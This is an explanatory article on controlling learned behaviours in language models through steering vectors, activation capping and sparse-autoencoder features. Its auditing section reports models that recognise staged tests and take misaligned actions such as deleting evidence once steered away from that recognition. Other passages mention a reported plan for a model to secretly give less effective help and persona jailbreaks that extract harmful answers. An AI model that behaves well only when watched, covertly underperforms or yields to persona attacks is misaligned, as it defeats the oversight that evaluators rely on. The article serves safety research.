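# Can Learned Behaviours in Neural Networks Be Switched On and Off Like Configuration Flags?

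## What it would mean for a behaviour to have a switch

A configuration flag is a setting that turns one function of a computer program completely on or off for every input and changes nothing else. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, would like this kind of control over behaviours the networks have learned, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or answering briefly, and sometimes over knowledge, for example of virology. This is easy in an ordinary program, because a programmer wrote each function and knows where it is. A language model learns to flatter through training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network's output fits a very large set of examples. Nothing in ordinary training requires the numbers behind flattery to be in one place or to affect only flattery. Researchers disagree about whether switches for learned behaviours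 already exist, whether developers have to build them in, and whether a plain instruction works well enough.

### What makes a flag a flag

Software teams often use flags to ship code that they are not yet ready to turn on. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes a team that rewrites one algorithm in a town-planning game while colleagues go on using the old one. Stripped down, such a flag looks like this:

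```
if flag_is_on("new_algorithm"):
    run_new_version()
else:
    run_old_version()
```

The two versions sit in separate functions, and the program runs exactly one of them. The flag owes its reliability to that fork, which the programmers put there on purpose. An ideal flag meets five conditions, and a switch for a learned behaviour would have to meet them too:

- Completeness: the switch changes the whole behaviour. With flattery off, the model does not flatter a little less; it does not flatter.
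- Reach: the switch works on every input, including rare topics, odd wordings and messages that someone wrote to defeat it.
- Specificity: the switch changes nothing else. Any other change it causes is a side effect.
- Persistence: the setting holds until someone entitled to change it does so. A long conversation or some further training does not flip it back.
- Composition: people can set several switches independently, and each does the same thing whatever the position of the others.

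Research on the internals of language models has already used measures similar to completeness and specificity. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) altered a model's internal encoding of one grammatical property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then used separately trained classifiers to check whether that property had changed (completeness, C) and whether another had stayed the same (which they call selectivity, S). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does almost nothing, with C = 0.1 and S = 1, therefore scores only 0.18. Every method they tried involved a tradeoff between the two. The model was BERT, which is now old and small, and the scores describe its internal encoding rather than its behaviour, so the study is more useful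 as a template for measurement than as evidence about current models.

Flags that people write by hand can also fail to meet the conditions. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) collects cases from telephone software. In one, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. Each feature works alone but the two fail together, which is a failure of composition. Hodgson, writing about software in general, tells teams that they need not test every combination of flags because most flags do not interact. Zave explains that interactions are especially common in telephony because all its features modify one basic service. A language model looks more like the telephone network in this respect, since all its behaviours act on the choice of the next piece of text.

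*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes a costlier case. Knight, a stockbroker, reused a flag that had once activated a trading function called Power Peg. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2012 a technician copied the replacement code to seven servers and missed the eighth. When Knight set the flag to "yes", seven servers ran the new function and the eighth ran Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. Power Peg had been off for nine years, but throughout that time changing one setting could still have run it. The difference between turning something off and deleting it matters just as much for neural networks.

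### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Suppose a user types, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I right?" A flattering model agrees, while a candid one answers that the capital is Canberra.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that computes the answer one small piece at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector's length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

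Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the final question mark can come to reflect "Australia", "Sydney" and "I think". A feed-forward block works on each position separately. One common reading treats this block as a memory: it holds many pattern detectors, and each detector that responds adds its own stored vector to the stream. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

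x′ = x + attention(x and earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Yes" might get 0.7 and "No" 0.2. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Seen from here, flattery is a tilt in these probabilities towards "Yes" when the user has already stated an opinion.

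The numbers in the matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and the current input, so they differ from one input to the next. A change to the weights therefore stays in the model and can affect every later conversation, while a change to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it.

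Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) similarly notes that later layers can use, transform or amplify signals from single components. So a small addition halfway through the network can influence everything after it. This helps anyone who wants to increase candour, but the same addition can also disturb brevity or refusal.

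A developer can intervene in four places: the input, the activations, the weights, or the training that produces the weights. Changing the input could mean adding an instruction, and changing the activations could mean adding a steering vector, a direction that strengthens or weakens a behaviour. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) divides the options slightly differently and includes filters around the finished system. Such a filter could catch a flattering answer before the user sees it, but the network would still produce flattery.

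Intervening on activations requires some idea of how a network encodes a concept. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Circuits Updates* (2024), notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, calls a representation linear if concepts combine by adding their vectors and a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept. If flattery has such a direction, adding or subtracting a multiple of it should turn flattery up or down. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the weak one is so loose that hardly any finding could refute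 it. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, because the result can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. They also distinguish whether a network represents a concept from whether it uses that representation. A classifier may find flattery in the activations even though nothing later in the network depends on it, in which case pushing along that direction would do nothing.

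### Behaviours, capabilities and facts

The question about Australia involves three things that someone might want to switch. Agreeing with a mistaken user is a behaviour, meaning a pattern in what the model does. Recalling capitals is a capability, meaning something the model is able to do, whether or not it shows it. The third is a single fact, that Australia's capital is Canberra. A model that tells this user "Yes" may well answer "Canberra" when someone asks neutrally, so its agreement is poor evidence that the fact is missing. Deleting the fact would also not stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong about the capitals of Turkey and Brazil.

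Capabilities are the hardest of these to define. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin complain that the field tests for capabilities without having examined what it means for a model to be able to do something. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a working definition: a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, and the result holds up under small changes of wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire. This distinction is decisive for virology, because a determined user could still extract the knowledge from a model that merely declines to answer, but not from one that is unable to. Siddiqui and colleagues call making a model decline suppression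 and making it unable removal, and they judge that the usual training on example refusals and human preferences mostly suppresses. The distinction matters less for flattery, since a user who never encounters it has little reason to care whether the model could still produce it, provided that the setting persists.

Results do not even carry over reliably from one sort of fact to another. Lee and colleagues describe work in which the link from a country to its capital was linear in two models, but the link from a company to its chief executive was not, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training data. An editing method that relies on linearity could therefore work on capitals and fail on chief executives, and we could infer little from either result about flattery, which appears across all topics.

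### A table of effects

A small invented example shows how one would test a set of switches. A model receives 100 mixed prompts. With every switch in its normal position it flatters on 40 of them, refuses 30 and answers 50 briefly. Testers then turn off one behaviour at a time and count again. Ideal flags would produce these changes:

| Behaviour turned off | Flattering answers | Refusals | Brief answers |
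|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Only the diagonal has entries. If the flattery row were −25, +12, −8 instead, the −25 would be a failure of completeness, since 15 flattering answers would remain. The +12 would be a side effect, because turning flattery off would make the model refuse 12 more prompts. One possible cause is entanglement, which means that two behaviours depend on shared machinery, so changing one changes the other.

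There are other possible causes. Refusals tend to be short, so a model that stops refusing will usually give fewer short answers, however cleanly its parts are separated. The zero for brevity in the refusal row would be a fair requirement only if the testers counted brevity on just the 70 prompts that the model answers whether the refusal switch is on or off.

A zero in the table can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose that turning off flattery leads the model to answer ten dangerous requests that it used to refuse, and to refuse ten harmless ones that it used to answer. Refusals still number 30, so the table shows no change. The table in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. It covers 67 behaviours, with a row for each behaviour steered and a column for each one measured. Each entry is the average of 96 slopes, one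 per prompt, which estimate how fast the measured behaviour's score rises with the strength of the intervention. This average is a good summary of what a switch tends to do but not of its reach, because a diagonal entry at half its ideal size could mean half as much flattery on every prompt, or none on half the prompts and no improvement on the rest.

Each row of the table changes only one switch, so checking whether switches work in combination takes further tests. Three switches have eight joint settings, and 67 would have about 150 quintillion. Hodgson's advice to skip most combinations assumes that flags rarely interact, which has to be shown first for a neural network. Testing persistence means repeating the whole table after long conversations, attempts to undo the setting, or more training.

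### The competing views

The most optimistic view is that trained networks already contain switches and researchers only have to find them. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and change activations, bases this view on the linear representation hypothesis, but notes that not every representation is perfectly linear.

Sceptics hold that behaviours are too entangled to be switched individually. Ordinary training improves a network's output but puts little pressure on the network to become modular, with parts that someone can change or remove separately. Experiments by Ong and colleagues support the sceptics, because steering one behaviour commonly changed many others.

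Others take a more practical view and see little need to intervene inside the network. They argue that because models follow instructions, the sentence "Do not flatter me" in the input is already a switch, and any user can write it. The doubts are about how widely such an instruction applies and how long it lasts, since the next message may contradict it.

Others accept that ordinary training tangles behaviours together and conclude that developers must build in separable parts from the start. For instance, developers could confine what a network learns about virology to weights they can later detach. This would give the network something like the fork in Hodgson's program. It would also require developers to decide before training which behaviours will need a switch.

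## The case that behaviours are directions inside the network

If flattery is a direction in a model's activations, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests, a developer could build a switch for it without understanding how the network produces flattery. She would take the difference between the activations behind flattering answers and those behind candid ones, then subtract it from the residual stream whenever the model runs. Proponents of this view think a steering vector only enlarges or shrinks a difference that training has already created, since a model that flatters some users and not others must differ internally between the two cases.

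Refusal is the best-known example. Researchers have linked it to a direction, and manipulating that direction changes how often a model refuses, as Raj recounts in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). Others defend the approach because it is simple and useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate way of breaking down activations, and found that plain steering vectors did better whenever they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

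### From paired examples to a steering vector

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from hundreds of multiple-choice questions with two answers. In one of them a user might say that Sydney is Australia's capital, with answer A agreeing and answer B correcting him. The experimenter makes two copies of the question, one ending in the letter of the flattering answer and the other in the letter of the candid one. The network reads both, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the final letter. Because the two texts differ in a single token, subtracting one record from the other cancels the topic, the tone and the length. What remains still includes the difference between "A" and "B", so the flattering answer should be A in some questions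 and B in others. The steering vector is the mean of the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × sum of [a(question, flattering answer) − a(question, candid answer)]

where a(…) is the activation at one chosen layer. While the model writes an answer, the experimenter replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

A positive multiplier α should produce more flattery and a negative one less.

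Someone still has to choose the layer, the token positions and α. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller of their two Llama 2 chat models. Their plots suggest that the first layers are ineffective because activations for refusing and complying answers are mixed together at layer 9 and separate at layer 10. The best layer varies by model. Raj found it in the middle of two Llama models and a Mistral model, but at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

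They then gave the larger model 50 new questions per behaviour and recorded the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. These are four of their seven behaviours, where corrigibility means accepting changes that developers want to make:

| Behaviour | α = −1 | No steering | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
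| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of the scores moved in the intended direction, but none came near 0 or 1. Adding the sycophancy vector even lowered sycophancy slightly. That vector worked better in free text. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model praised the idea with α = 2 and advised against it with α = −2. The vectors also added to the effect of written instructions. An instruction to be corrigible raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

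### A worked example in three dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose two pairs of answers give these activations:

| Pair | Flattering | Candid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 5, 2) | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |

The mean difference v = (2, 1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the unit vector is u = v/3. The score s = h · u measures how far an activation h lies along the flattery direction. The flattering examples score 5 and 4.3, and both candid ones score 1.7.

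A new message produces the activation h = (1, 8, 4), which has length 9 and a score of (2 + 8 + 8)/3 = 6. With α = −1, the activation becomes (−1, 7, 2) and the score falls to 3. With α = −2, it becomes (−3, 6, 0) and the score falls to 0.

The value of α means little by itself, because both v and the residual stream vary in length from layer to layer and from model to model. A push of length 3 is large if activations typically have length 9 and negligible if they have length 300. Raj therefore states strength relative to the size of the stream:

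η = |α| × (length of v) / (average length of h at that layer)

If the average activation here has length 9, α = −1 corresponds to η = 1/3, a push one third as long as the typical activation. Raj used η = 0.20 to compare different layers fairly.

### A dial with a limited working range

A critic can fairly call α a dial rather than a switch, because it can take any value, while a flag has only two. Most values of α are useless. Very small ones have no noticeable effect, and large ones spoil the text, which is why Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small.

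Raj measured how strongly chat models can be steered before their general abilities suffer. He took four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and steered seven behaviours up and down in each, for a total of 56 cases. For each case he chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three knowledge and reasoning tests by more than a set number of percentage points. He then retested each setting on new questions. To pass, the results had to rule out a loss larger than the limit statistically. With a limit of one point, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer at all, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed, and with five points, 43 of 56 did. Because the criterion was strict, some of the failures at one point may reflect small samples rather than real damage.

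Across all the settings Raj selected, steering shifted the probability of the targeted answer by about 12 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length barely shifted it. The directions are therefore real, but a drop from 60% to 48% leaves a behaviour far from switched off. In free writing, where a language model graded the answers from 0 to 4, sycophancy fell from 2.29 to 1.35 when he subtracted the vector and rose to 2.77 when he added it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way he steered. Raj concludes that steering has a usable range that depends on the model, behaviour and layer, "rather than a universal control knob".

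### Setting a value instead of shifting it

Some of this weakness comes from addition itself. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, adding a vector takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not fix how the model ends up behaving. Defenders of steering have several ways round this. With u and s as above, the main operations are:

- Adding: h′ = h + αv. Every score moves by the same amount.
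- Projecting out: h′ = h − su. Every score becomes 0.
- Capping: h′ = h − max(s − τ, 0)u. Scores above a threshold τ come down to τ, and the rest stay where they were.
- Gating: h′ = h + αv if the input passes some test, and h′ = h if it does not.

The table gives the scores after each operation for three inputs with initial scores of 6, 4 and 0. The cap is τ = 3, roughly midway between the scores of the candid and flattering examples, and the gate opens when the score is above 3.

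| Operation | Starts at 6 | Starts at 4 | Starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add −2v | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gate at 3, then add −2v | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The third input needed no correction, but addition pushes its score far past any in the candid examples. The other operations do not change it. Projecting out gives every input a score of 0, which is not obviously right because the candid examples scored 1.7. Capping needs a well-chosen threshold, and gating needs a good test.

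Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a gate that adds the refusal vector only when a prompt appears harmful. They computed a condition vector by comparing activations on 4,050 harmful prompts with activations on harmless ones. As the model reads a prompt, their program measures how closely the activation aligns with the condition vector. If the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the program adds the refusal vector from then on. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and which side of it counts as harmful. On new prompts, one model's refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Without the gate, the refusal vector increased refusals of both.

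The same program accepts rules such as "refuse if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything except one topic. This worked better when the permitted topic was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, which are harder to distinguish from other requests. Rules that removed refusal for some topics while adding it for others sometimes interfered with each other.

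A threshold removes part of the critic's objection, because the gate applies the intervention either fully or not at all. But the behaviour can still be partial. In the model above, the refusal switch failed on one harmful request in six, either because the gate stayed shut or because the intervention was too weak.

Gated steering also came close to everyday use. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would give less effective help with a narrow set of requests about frontier AI development without telling the user, and it listed steering vectors among the methods. After strong criticism of the secrecy, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), the safeguard instead passes such requests to an older model.

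### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

Capping has worked on staying in character as a helpful assistant, a much broader behaviour than flattery. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, while answering the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the mean over all characters from the mean for the model's default answers to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities, with invented names and birthplaces, and pushing hard often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

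This direction is useful in practice because some attacks work by giving the model a character that would comply with harmful requests. These attacks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Models also drifted along this direction without an attack, mostly in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature.

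A constant push towards the Assistant end reduces harmful answers, but Anthropic, in its summary of the work, warns that it could also hurt the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore set a floor instead. With u now the unit vector along the Assistant Axis,

h′ = h − min(h · u − τ, 0)u

which raises any score below τ to τ and does nothing to the rest. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the scores they had recorded across 912,000 answers. One layer was not enough, so they applied the floor at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and at 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to the character attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic's summary puts the fall at roughly 50%.) In one simulated conversation, Llama had drifted into playing a distressed user's romantic companion and responded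 with enthusiasm when the user hinted at self-harm. The floor prevented that response.

This is one of the best results for the view that behaviours are directions, because the effect is large and the measured side effects are small. But a 60% reduction from the original rates would still leave a quarter to a third of the attacks succeeding. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of test, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not carry over to other languages, so the floor fails the condition of reach.

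### Persona vectors and steering during training

Finding a direction used to require a hand-made set of examples for each behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates this. A developer supplies the name of a trait and a short description, and a program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The difference between the activations on the two sets of answers is the persona vector. The main tests used two small open models and three traits: "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the vectors made the models talk about unethical acts, flatter the user and invent facts, respectively. Prompts also changed the activations along these vectors before the model began its answer, which a gate would need in order to act in time.

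Training can shift these traits by accident. Models that Anthropic trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems became more "evil", more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the persona vectors afterwards reversed the change but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anthropic also tried adding the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards, which it calls preventative steering. The added vector already moves the activations towards the trait, so there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. In these experiments, the traits stayed low once the vector was removed, with little or no loss on MMLU.

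*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* puts numbers on the difference. The experimenters taught a model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more, perhaps because a new fact and an invented one both lie outside what the model had learned before. They then used the hallucination vector in each of the two ways, at the strength needed to bring hallucination back to its original level:

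| Use of the vector | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Added during training | 79% |
| Subtracted while the model answers | 37% |

At that strength, subtracting the vector at run time suppressed well over half of what the model had just learned, so the direction for making things up evidently overlaps with whatever the model uses to state recently learned facts. Preventative steering avoids most of this loss, but it isn't a switch, because the developer sets it before training and nobody can turn the trait up or down afterwards by changing that setting. It also alters the model when the training data is harmless and there is nothing to prevent. When the experimenters used it while training on correct medical answers, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, which may be a welcome change.

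### Steering as an auditing tool

Developers have also used steering on their most capable models, to check test results rather than to change the product. Anthropic tests its models in staged scenarios that give them a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 of these scenarios, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

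Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to switch off the model's recognition that it is being tested. The auditors collected 14 vectors. Four came from single pairs of prompts, for example one stating that the scenario is fictional and one stating that it is real, and ten came from sparse autoencoders. They subtracted each vector at every token position, tuning the strength by hand until it had a visible effect without garbling the text. All 14 made the model mention testing less often. Misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8 or 9 in 100 with some vectors, though the figure was between 0 and 5 for most. Ten random vectors of comparable size reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions, so the increase was not just an effect of disturbing the network.

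Nanda considers this a model of useful interpretability, and he credits the simplest method, subtracting the difference between two prompts. The sparse-autoencoder vectors also deserve some credit, because one of them was among the two vectors that increased several kinds of misbehaviour in longer audits. The experiment is more convincing as a way to study the model than as a way to switch a behaviour on or off, because Anthropic could not rule out that its vectors had captured some ethical behaviour along with test recognition, or that steering had slightly damaged the model's reasoning. The effect also depended on the scenario, and misaligned actions stayed at zero in a set of tests about financial crime.

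Later audits have been harder to interpret. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention testing less often but hardly changed its rate of misalignment. Hua tentatively guesses that Opus's good behaviour depended less on the thought of being tested. Alternatively, the vectors may have suppressed the remarks without removing Opus's recognition that it was being tested. Hua would have steered at several layers to eliminate the remarks before trusting the result.

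In June 2026 Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos 5, steering at every layer with a push of only about 0.01 times the typical activation length. Of three vectors meant to capture test recognition, one clearly reduced the remarks and increased misaligned behaviour. For comparison, the auditors steered with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Some of these changed misaligned behaviour about as much, which makes the result less persuasive than the one for Sonnet 4.5.

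The question was still open in November, when *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal states had linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how that recognition changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

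## The case that sparse features make cleaner switches

A steering vector made by subtraction contains everything that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose the flattering answers in a developer's collection are also warmer and less formal than the candid ones. The vector then includes some warmth and informality, and subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal as well as more candid. Careful pairing helps only with the differences the developer has thought of. The hallucination vector that also suppressed newly learned facts may have been such a mixture.

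A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate a model's behaviours automatically. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each feature has its own direction and, ideally, one meaning. If flattery and warmth are separate features, a developer can change one and leave the other alone. Training the autoencoder doesn't require labelled examples of each behaviour, so the dictionary may contain features for behaviours that nobody thought to look for.

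### Encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values. Each feature i has its own encoder weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The maximum turns negative results into 0, so most features are inactive on any one token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant vector b:

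ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, where every direction has length 1:

loss = (length of h − ĥ)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the experimenters choose its weight λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use every feature on every token, and the features could be meaningless. Each active feature adds to the penalty, so training favours a dictionary of features that recur in many texts. There can be more features than the activation has dimensions because feature directions may overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition.

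The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. The activations rebuilt from these features left up to 35% of the variance in the originals unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and guessing what they share. Templeton and colleagues took a few features with obvious meanings and had another model grade how well the text that activated each one matched its label. Text that activated a feature strongly matched well, and text that activated it weakly matched less closely. They found it much harder to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present. Those missed cases matter for a switch, because switching off a feature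 that is active on only half of all flattery would leave the other half in place.

### Clamping, step by step

Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value c whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the usual procedure, which the program repeats at every token:

1. Encode the activation h to get the feature values.
2. Decode them to get ĥ, and keep the error e = h − ĥ.
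3. Replace the value of one feature with c.
4. Decode the altered list.
5. Add e back and pass the result to the rest of the model.

A made-up dictionary with three features for two-dimensional activations illustrates the arithmetic. The encoder again sets negative results to 0, and the decoder's constant is 0.

| Feature | Encoder | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | h₁ − 0.75h₂ | (1, 0) |
| Warmth | 1.25h₂ − 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
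| Formality | −h₂ | (0, −1) |

For the activation h = (5, 4), the encoder gives flattery 2, warmth 4 and formality 0. Decoding gives 2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 3.2), so the error is (0.6, 0.8). To turn flattery off, the program changes the 2 to 0. The altered list decodes to (2.4, 3.2), and adding the error back gives (3, 4).

The five steps amount to a single formula:

h′ = h + (c − f)d

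Clamping therefore still pushes along a direction, but the size of the push depends on how active the feature already is. If an input contains no flattery, f is 0, and clamping it to 0 changes nothing.

Clamping also removes less than projecting out the flattery direction, which would give (0, 4). The activation's score of 5 along that direction is made up of 2 from flattery, 2.4 from warmth, whose direction overlaps with it, and 0.6 from the error. Projection removes all 5, while clamping removes only the 2 from flattery. This example illustrates the argument for sparse features, which depends on the dictionary having divided the activation correctly.

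Adding the error back preserves everything the dictionary did not capture, which can include part of the target. Suppose the developer clamps warmth to 0 instead, giving (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The encoder now gives a warmth of 1.25 × 0.8 − 1 = 0, but the error is exactly one unit of the warmth direction, so some warmth remains in the activation.

### Golden Gate Claude

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge.

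For 24 hours in May 2024, the company let the public talk to a model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) lists some typical replies. Asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

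The demonstration clearly showed that changing a feature researchers had identified from the texts that activate it also changed what the model wrote, even on subjects unrelated to bridges. This required no instruction in the input and no further training. Anthropic called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, which is a fair description of an edit to one feature but not evidence that the change in behaviour was precise. The company published no count of side effects with the demonstration and warned that the model might behave in jarring ways. It later made such counts for 29 features related to social bias. The demonstration also only turned a feature up, to a value far above any it reaches in ordinary text, and did not test whether turning it down would stop the model from talking about the bridge.

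Other experiments by Templeton and colleagues were closer to the behaviours that developers want to switch. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unmodified model answered that it was an old idiom. When the researchers set a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum, the model called the user an unmatched genius. When they set a feature that is active on code errors to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault were not there. These are single examples with features the researchers selected, and the researchers did not rigorously compare their features with other ways of steering.

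### AxBench and the reply to it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison on two small open models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and with 9 billion parameters. They used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of features in Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders, so there was a matching feature for each one. The steered model had to work the concept into its answers to everyday instructions. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

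score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the whole score 0. A model that responds to every request with fluent talk about a bridge therefore earns nothing. These were the averages for four of the methods:

| Method | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained for the concept | 0.615 |
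| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The third method is essentially the crude vector that sparse features were supposed to improve on. It had an advantage because Wu and colleagues computed it from labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoder feature had only its existing label. But when they used the same examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the autoencoder's steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. A vector that they trained for both detection and steering reached 0.543, so the weakness does not seem to come from pushing along a direction.

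The main comparison added the feature's direction to the activations instead of clamping the feature. In a separate test, clamping did worse on average, although it did markedly better on the larger model. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which a language model had written. Such labels often name particular words and miss broader ideas.

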